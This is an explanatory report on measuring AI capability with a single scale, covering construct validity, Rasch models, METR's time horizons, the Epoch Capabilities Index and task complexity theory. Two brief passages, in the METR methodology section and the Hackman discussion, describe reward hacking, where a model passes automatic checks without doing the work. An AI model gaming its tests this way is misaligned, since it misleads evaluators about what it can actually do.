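# Can AI capability progress be validly measured on a single task complexity scale?

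## What would it mean for a single scale of AI capability to be valid?

People who track AI progress often summarize it in one number. The best known is the time horizon, published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to the results of many AI systems on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. These numbers are influential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), credits METR's plot of time horizons with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development.

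Two tasks might each take a skilled person four hours. In one, a software engineer writes a program that reads files in a documented format, and automatic checks show immediately whether each part works. In the other, a hospital ward manager rebuilds the weekend rota after three nurses call in sick. She phones around, each answer changes what is possible for the next shift, and she won't know until Sunday night whether the plan held. The two tasks are equal in human time, meaning how long skilled people take. If an AI system succeeds at the first task nine times in ten and at the second one time in ten, its average success rate is 50%, which is far from its rate on either task. One number can still describe its ability at both, but only under conditions that are easier to state than to meet.

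### Constructs and validity

Nobody can observe an ability directly. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what people interpret it as measuring. The problem of construct validity arises when testers have no definitive standard to check a measurement against. They can check a typing test against actual typing, but they have no such standard for anxiety or "AI capability".

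One of their examples resembles the use of human time in the AI case, because both use a clock reading to stand in for something else. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the hours since it last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as a need in the body's tissues will not accept that definition as equivalent, because it leaves out, among other things, how much energy the animal has spent.

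That alone is no reason to reject it. Cronbach and Meehl also describe how the thermometer came to be accepted. People first judged heat by touch. The mercury column roughly agreed with touch, different observers got similar readings, melting points were nearly constant on it, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why it worked. By then touch hardly mattered as a check. A proxy can stop depending on the judgement that first supported it, provided that using the proxy makes other regularities sharper. That seems a fair standard for a capability scale too.

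In practice, researchers look for two patterns in the scores, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates with mathematics benchmarks. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and more strongly than they correlate with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

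Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two common problems with tests. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as a suite made up only of automatically checked tasks would miss whatever the rota demands. Scores can also reflect things unrelated to the construct. A history exam written in difficult prose lowers the scores of poor readers who know their history, and an AI system may lose points for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. Scores can also be too high, because a test taker already knows the passage in a reading test or because the test questions were in an AI system's training data.

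In test theory, validity belongs to the inferences drawn from a test. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, adds that more ambitious claims are more useful and need more support, and that evidence for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of it. A score can also be unsuitable for a particular use even when its interpretation is sound. So a time horizon might support the claim that a system completes longer programming tasks than last year's, but give no support to the claim that it will soon be able to run a hospital ward.

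### Complexity is not difficulty

A task can be called hard because it is complex or because it is difficult. Task complexity is a property of the task's structure, meaning how many acts and pieces of information it involves, how they depend on each other and how they change. The organizational psychologist Robert Wood treated these as three separate dimensions. Difficulty is how likely a given person or AI system is to fail, so it depends on who attempts the task. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes the same steps whoever does it, but most people will make a mistake that a calculator wouldn't.

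Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017) warn in *Beyond Psychometrics* that researchers who merge complexity and difficulty end up reasoning in a circle. They say a task is difficult because it is complex, and their evidence that it is complex is that people find it difficult. An experiment from the paper's own field, which studies how people learn to control simulated systems, shows that the two can differ. Experimenters gave people the same system under different labels. Some saw light, water and temperature acting on cherries, leaves and beetles, while others saw dials A, B and C acting on displays X, Y and Z. The cherry-tree group learned less about the system and controlled it worse. They seem to have started with ideas about how cherry trees work, some of which were wrong for this system.

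Beckmann and colleagues use a wider definition of complexity than the one above and include circumstances such as labels as a possible source of it. On either definition, counting the task's parts would not have predicted the result. Difficulty depends partly on what the solver brings to the task. An AI system brings something different from a student or an engineer, so tasks may not rank in the same order of difficulty for it as for people.

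Human time is a third quantity. It comes from watching people work, so it mixes the amount of work with whatever slows people down. A four-hour task may consist of forty steps that each depend on the last, or of one simple step repeated four hundred times.

### Ability and difficulty on one line

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together, from nothing but a table of successes and failures. Both the time horizon and the ECI draw on it. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, gives each test taker one number and each item one number:

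P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Here exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is 0, so the exponential is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

If the AI system from the opening example has ability 0, its 90% success rate on the file reader gives that task a difficulty of about −2.2, and its 10% success rate on the rota gives that task a difficulty of about 2.2. For the rota, the success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(2.2)) = 1 / (1 + 9.0), or 10%. A single ability number can reproduce both success rates because the tasks differ in difficulty. These difficulties also predict that a successor with ability 1 will complete the file reader 96% of the time and the rota 23% of the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by 2.72 on every task.

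The model can fail because a system's results on different tasks may imply different abilities. Suppose a rival system scores 80% on the file reader and 30% on the rota. The first result implies an ability of about −0.8 and the second an ability of about 1.4, so no single number fits both. Under the one-parameter model, a system that is better than another at one task must be better at all of them, so the model cannot fit two systems whose ranking changes from task to task. Real results never fit perfectly, so the practical test is whether a second ability number improves the fit enough to justify adding it.

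Human time has played no part in this. The two tasks take people equally long, yet their difficulties are 4.4 units apart. If human time predicts difficulty, it does so only on average, over many tasks of the same length. "One ability number is enough" and "human time predicts difficulty" are therefore separate claims, though critics of the time horizon sometimes conflate them. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single dimension of difficulty may still be useful even where human time predicts it poorly.

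### What the numbers allow

A scale's type determines how much arithmetic it supports. The usual classification comes from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race, where second place may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind first. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length of time, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

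Rasch abilities have no true zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted success rates the same. If the model fits, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success by equal factors, so in that limited sense the scale is an interval scale.

The type of a scale depends on what the number is meant to measure, not on its unit. This is easy to overlook with the time horizon because it is expressed in minutes and hours. Four hours is twice two hours, but a system with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. The gain in capability from two hours to four may not even equal the gain from four to eight.

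Some statisticians think people take Stevens's types too seriously. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them to guide the design of statistical software. Stevens did not mind psychologists averaging ordinal scores, because this often led to fruitful results. But he added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, and that caveat is what matters for a claim about the speed of progress.

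### Three uses

The least demanding use of a capability scale is to rank systems, which only requires putting them in the right order for the work in question. Of the two systems above, the rival does better on an even mix of file readers and rotas, by 55% to 50%. If nine jobs in ten are file readers, the original system does better, by 82% to 75%. When the order changes like this, we can't say which system is better without specifying the mix of tasks.

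Measuring how fast systems improve requires more of a scale. Saying that progress was steady, or that it sped up after some date, means comparing the size of gains at different points on the scale. Equal steps must therefore mean equal progress, which Nguyen and Fithian call comparability. Without this property, a scale could rank every system correctly and still be badly misleading about the pace of progress.

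Forecasting when AI will do work that nobody has yet tested it on requires the most from a scale. A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will be able to rebuild ward rotas has to assume that the trend in ability continues. She also needs to know how difficult the task is for AI, but item response theory gives a difficulty only after somebody has tried the task. So she has to estimate it from something she can know beforehand, such as how long the task takes people, and that attribute must predict difficulty in hospital management as well as in the software tasks where METR measured it. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem for counsellors, who must forecast behaviour in situations where no one has ever checked the test. Correlations from old situations aren't enough for such a forecast, so it has to rely on the construct.

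Nguyen and Fithian turn these requirements into a checklist of five conditions for scales tied to an outside measure like human time: (1) the tasks are representative of real ones; (2) one number per system and one per task describe the results well; (3) the outside measure is accurate and means the same thing on every task; (4) the outside measure predicts difficulty; and (5) equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Their analysis assumes the first three and examines only the last two.

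Whether a single scale is valid may well depend on its use. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gives a small example from a public leaderboard, using 421 model configurations (a model at a given reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. By a rule Zhu fixed in advance, the scores showed one underlying factor, and the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Yet on the 96 configurations with complete scores, three factors predicted a held-out work benchmark modestly better than one did. This held for linear methods, which fit best, but reversed for methods built on decision trees. A single index therefore loses little as a summary of that leaderboard, but someone who wants to predict scores on another benchmark might do better with more factors.

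### How often benchmark designers check

Any scale that pools benchmarks depends on what those benchmarks measure, which their designers often leave vague. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) selected 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks from 46,114 published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts coded the articles, with one main reviewer for each.

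Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Designers described the target as a composite of several abilities in 61.2% of cases and as a single whole in 36.5%. Many benchmark scores therefore combine several abilities even before anyone merges them into an index. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems.

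Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. That count is generous, since it includes designers who only suggested that their test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The sample leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review and everything after 2024, including the first time-horizon plot, from March 2025.

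## How do today's single-number scales work?

AI systems reach the top of new benchmarks faster and faster. A benchmark can't separate new systems once they all score near 100%, and a test hard enough for them gives older systems close to zero. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their most serious complaint about existing benchmarks is this limited range, which left them no good way to put GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on one scale with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 from 2025. They also object that many benchmarks use artificial tasks, or tasks picked because current models fail at them, which skews any comparison with people.

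Measuring tasks by how long they take people seemed to avoid these problems. The same unit covers everything from a three-second question to a month-long project, and readers who have never seen the benchmark can understand it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers this the best available way to make benchmark results intuitive.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents (systems that take many actions in a row towards a goal) seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any one step. If so, long tasks should be hard for AI largely because of their length.

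### Choosing and timing the tasks

The 2025 paper uses 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest take people one to thirty seconds. In one, the test taker picks out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from a collection named HCAST and take one minute to thirty hours. In a 56-minute example, the test taker works out conversion rules from sample files, then writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The last seven, from a collection named RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Software scores every task, which rules out work like the ward rota.

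METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and hard to split up. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The rule also excludes a four-hour job made up of one simple step repeated four hundred times, so METR's human time is a better stand-in for complexity than duration alone would be.

To get the human times, METR paid software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally received the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

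A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by factors, because one very slow person raises it less than the ordinary average. In a later note for METR on the paper's limits, one of its main authors estimates that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

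METR's average also leaves out failed attempts, which probably matters more. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that, but the average ignores this. METR excludes failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

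### From test runs to a horizon

METR then gives the tasks to an AI model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with tools and returns the results of its actions. Each model attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 paper, and METR now uses six attempts. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring method without doing the work.

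The result is a list of tasks for each system, each with a human time and a record of successes and failures. METR fits a logistic curve to this list. With human time counted in doublings, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × log₂(horizon / human time)))

The fitting procedure finds the horizon and slope that best match the system's record. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that no one family dominates. The formula closely resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. But the Rasch model estimates each task's difficulty from the test takers' results, while METR sets it in advance from human time. The method therefore assumes the fourth condition on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist, that the outside measure predicts difficulty.

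Take a system with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) = 1 / (1 + 3.32), or 23%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −3 | 86% |
| 1 hour | −1 | 65% |
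| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 8 hours | +2 | 23% |
| 32 hours | +4 | 8% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer. This system fails about one in seven 15-minute tasks and still completes some that take a person most of a working week. If its successor has a four-hour horizon and the same slope, each success rate in the table will apply to tasks twice as long, so the rate for the eight-hour task will rise from 23% to 35%.

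METR also reports the 80% horizon, the human time at which the curve passes through 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below the two-hour 50% horizon, at 24 minutes, or about a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7.

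Because each system has its own slope, the choice of 50% or 80% can decide which system is ahead. Another system with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1 is behind the example system at 50%, but its 80% horizon of 34 minutes is ten minutes longer. The two horizons also aren't independent, because both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers. If a new system improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the system is no worse at any task. The note for METR acknowledges this and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted such a curve.

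### The trend and its versions

In the 2025 paper, GPT-2 has a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for twelve leading models and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by repeating the whole analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and test runs. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

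In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite with a larger one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the two versions, by which time the old suite also had results for newer models:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
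| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed between the old and new task suites, but that comparison is partly circular because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their old time horizons in both estimates. For the period since 2023, where each suite has its own results, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new suite.

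The models had not changed, but the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. METR also switched testing software, but most of the change came from the tasks and from chance differences between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it has never had strict rules for what goes into the suite. The growth rate therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes, so the first condition on the checklist, that the tasks represent real ones, affects the trend as well as each model's estimate.

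The other concern is the row on measured times, since 26 of the 31 long tasks have no human time from actual attempts. Many errors in these times would not affect the trend. If every human time were ten times too long, all the horizons would fall by the same factor and the line would keep its slope. Ten is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the forecast date for any given horizon would slip by about two years. An error that grows with task length is worse, because it bends the line. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and asks METR for the data to test this. The long-run doubling is better supported than the recent acceleration.

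By early 2026 the suite was also running out of tasks that the best systems failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the data that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where success falls to 50% to locate that point. When a system completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

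In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model can do. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic, but the task results alone can't confirm this without an upper bound.

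METR published an update on its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, including some that call for judgement, on which AI did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The update also has an appendix on modelling a quantity abbreviated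 MCI, but the press reported on the time horizon.

The original plot showed a doubling every seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. The new rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, multiplies it by ten. Both press reports wrongly give the original doubling time as four months, which makes the two rates look almost the same. Four months is close to the Time Horizon 1.1 figure for models since 2023. The lengths of the new tasks are again at least partly estimates, so the doubt about long tasks probably applies to the new rate too.

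### What a horizon does not mean

METR has put a fair amount of effort into correcting misreadings. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, lists some of them, and the author's note on limits has a longer list.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The most common mistake is to read it as the time a system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go, where a person would write a bit, test it and revise.

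GPT-5's 50% success rate at its time horizon comes mostly from a mixture of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't, as with the file reader and the rota, rather than from an even chance on each task. Its horizon was around two hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

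A time horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't carry over to other kinds. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method elsewhere, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because the systems see poorly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The author's note puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes. It also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between pay and its model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, although pay should roughly follow the hours of work. The author says he still doesn't know why.

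"Human time" is the time a task takes a newcomer, such as a freelancer or someone in their first week. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real fixes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a system with an eight-hour horizon would match between half an hour and an hour and a half of a maintainer's work. Using newcomers' times is a problem for the third condition on the checklist, that human time means the same thing on every task, because what a newcomer lacks will differ from task to task.

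For these reasons, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day. METR adds that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has results that software can't score. In follow-up work, AI performance fell substantially when METR judged the results as a whole rather than only by automatic checks. Users also can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the system in the worked example reaches 98% only on tasks of up to about 80 seconds.

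Even that figure relies on a part of the curve where METR has little data. The author estimates in a note that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

It is unclear what a time horizon of months would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require collaboration. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's data don't show which, because none of the tasks involve back-and-forth with a person.

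The numbers are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the original suite, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's horizon. Still, he sees no point in caring whether a new model beats the last record by 10% or 20%.

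He still defends the slope. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one of them has little effect on the estimated growth rate. For instance, it matters little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This is a good defence of the long-run trend for software tasks, and the note claims little beyond that.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without human time altogether. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes it as similar to an IQ test, designed to capture a broad capability that is useful for many tasks. For every benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to the models' scores, which run from 0 to 1:

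expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This has the form of the Rasch model, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks and a separate slope for each benchmark. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability near the benchmark's difficulty. METR's formula instead has a separate slope for each AI system.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 130 should score 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 73%. With a slope of 0.4, the same two models would score 2% and 98%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models very well within a narrow range but barely separates them outside it, so a benchmark with a gentle slope stays useful for longer.

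Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that also took other benchmarks, rather than deciding this in advance. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, Epoch AI can compare the old model with the new one although they never took the same test. The index can therefore keep tracking progress after a benchmark becomes too easy for new models. A model's number can also shift when other models' results are added. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it gives a model an ECI. In 2026 it moved to a Bayesian version of the fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the reason was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

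ECI units have no meaning outside the index, because different scales can fit the same benchmark scores equally well. If the two models' capabilities in the example above were 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150, with a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 2, the predicted scores would still be 27% and 73%. Like Rasch abilities, ECI scores have no true zero. Unlike in the Rasch model, the size of a unit is also arbitrary, because the slopes can change to match. Epoch AI therefore chose two reference points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. It could have chosen any others, and says it may revisit its choice.

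Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 on the ECI is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. When the ECI first appeared, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, or a factor of 16.

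The ECI is calculated without human times, so it doesn't depend on whether human time predicts difficulty for AI. Its weak points are the choice of benchmarks and the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable, but developers can train their models to do well on popular ones, and the index will then rate those models too highly. A specialized model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field. Epoch AI partly makes up for this by also publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 that performs on mathematics benchmarks like a typical model with an ECI of 160.

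### Difficulty ladders

A simpler approach sorts tasks or abilities into levels and finds the highest level a system can reach. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, sorts its problems into four tiers, with research-level problems in the fourth. Scores by tier show roughly where a system starts to fail, but the tiers form only an ordinal scale.

The most elaborate level-based scales come from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in beta, cover nine domains: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each domain has five levels with written descriptions. In the language domain, level 1 is keyword search, level 3 includes scoring essays, and level 5 describes a system that keeps learning throughout its life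 and can pick up any language from a small amount of data. Experts assign AI systems to levels by comparing test results and known examples with these descriptions. The published ratings date from the time of ChatGPT 4o, so they are too old to show what AI can do now, but they show how such a scale behaves.

Each level combines several dimensions. The language scale has six, including the number of languages, the kinds of input, reasoning and the ability to learn. All six are supposed to rise together from one level to the next, but in real systems they don't always. The OECD put the best language models at level 3 for language because they knew a great deal about the world but were weak at reasoning and did not learn after training. In problem solving, they could understand problems stated in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer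 to level 1.

The OECD's social interaction scale provides the clearest example of very different systems receiving the same rating. The OECD placed both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2, although they look very different on the scale's seven underlying dimensions. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO had a body, a basic identity and some social perception, but was worse than ChatGPT at solving social problems.

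## What do organizational psychologists mean by task complexity?

The OECD could place a chatbot and a robot dog on the same level because its scale combines several properties into one. Organizational psychologists faced this problem decades earlier when they tried to describe tasks. They wanted to explain why people work differently on different tasks, so they needed to describe a task independently of how people work on it.

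Hackman (1968), in *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research*, complained that researchers almost routinely gave people tasks in order to study something else, such as stress or leadership, and had no good way to describe how one task differed from another. The neglect mattered because, in another of his studies, differences among three types of task accounted for up to half the variance in some aspects of what groups produced.

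### Four ways to describe a task

Hackman found four approaches in the research of his time. Applied to the ward rota from the start of this report, they look like this:

| Approach | What it describes | For the rota |
|---|---|---|
| Task qua task | The materials and instructions | A staff list, three absences, the rules on rest, an instruction to cover every shift |
| Behaviour requirement | What anyone must do to succeed | Find a qualified replacement for each gap without breaking the rules on rest |
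| Behaviour description | What people typically do | Spend the afternoon on the phone, starting with whoever helped last time |
| Ability requirement | What the performer has to be good at | Planning, tact, remembering who can work when |

He wanted to know how tasks affect behaviour, so he rejected behaviour descriptions, which define a task by the very outcome he was trying to explain. He thought ability requirements were only slightly better, because they describe lasting traits of the performer rather than the task. He kept behaviour requirements because they depend only on what the task demands, whoever attempts it.

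Human time is a behaviour description in this scheme, since METR gets it by timing people. METR avoids the full circularity that worried Hackman, because it uses people's times to predict AI systems' success. A Rasch difficulty that researchers estimate from AI systems' own failures is circular, so it can't explain those failures. Human time has a related weakness, because it can show that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but not what about those tasks causes the failures. Hackman allowed that approaches he rejected might suit other purposes, and summarizing progress may well be one of them.

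Describing tasks by their own properties is difficult in practice because the list of possible properties is endless. Hackman quotes a description of a military task that specifies covering a mile in ten minutes on a smooth, level concrete road, on a sunny day without wind, in normal army boots. A few hundred such descriptions would be very long and still not show which details mattered. Hackman accepted the difficulty but thought nobody had yet shown that it could not be overcome.

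People also change the tasks they receive. A ward manager told to cover every shift may privately decide that her real job is to keep the goodwill of her best nurses. Hackman treated this redefinition as something people do with a task after they receive it. Some of the researchers he reviewed concluded instead that the task is whatever the performer takes it to be, but he objected that every description of a task would then need a description of the performer's motives. Reward hacking by AI systems fits Hackman's account reasonably well. For example, a system is told to write a working program but works on passing the checks instead.

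Instructions are part of the task, however. Beckmann and colleagues point out that people told to find out how a simulated system works have a different task, with a different complexity, from people told to hold the same system at target values.

### Wood's three dimensions

Wood (1986), in *Task complexity*, turned this idea into a measure. He held that every task has three essential components: products, acts and information cues. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020) sets out his definitions. Products are what the behaviour creates. An act is a pattern of behaviour with an identifiable purpose. Information cues are facts about the things at hand that the performer can use to make the judgements the task requires. For the ward manager, the product is a workable rota, ringing a nurse is an act, and the hours that nurse has already worked this week are a cue.

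From these, Wood derived an index for each of his dimensions.

Component complexity is the number of cues that each distinct act uses, added up over all the acts. Repeating an act adds nothing.

Coordinative complexity is the number of precedence relations, meaning cases where one act has to come before another.

Dynamic complexity is how much the other two indexes change during the task. An analyst can calculate it by measuring both indexes at several points in time and adding up the absolute values of the changes from each point to the next.

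Wood's total is a weighted sum:

total = α × component + β × coordinative + γ × dynamic

The weights α, β and γ determine how many cues one dependency or one unit of change counts as, but the definitions of the three dimensions don't specify these weights.

### Two four-hour tasks

Suppose the file format in the software engineer's task has 20 types of record. She writes a separate routine for each type, in any order, and each routine takes her 12 minutes. Each routine uses two cues, the entry in the documentation and a sample record, so component complexity is 20 × 2 = 40. The other two indexes are zero because no routine depends on another and the format doesn't change.

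The ward manager's task has six acts: list the gaps, ring the nurses who are off duty, check the rules on rest, swap shifts, book agency staff and publish the rota. Each act uses three cues, so component complexity is 18. Each act depends on all the acts before it, so coordinative complexity is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Halfway through, a fourth nurse calls in sick. This adds two acts, each with three cues and each dependent on all the acts before it. Component complexity rises to 24 and coordinative complexity to 28. Dynamic complexity is the sum of these increases, 6 + 13 = 19.

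| | File reader | Rota |
|---|---|---|
| Component | 40 | 18 |
| Coordinative | 0 | 15 |
| Dynamic | 0 | 19 |
| Component + coordinative | 40 | 33 |
| Component + 2 × coordinative | 40 | 48 |
| All three, equal weights | 40 | 52 |

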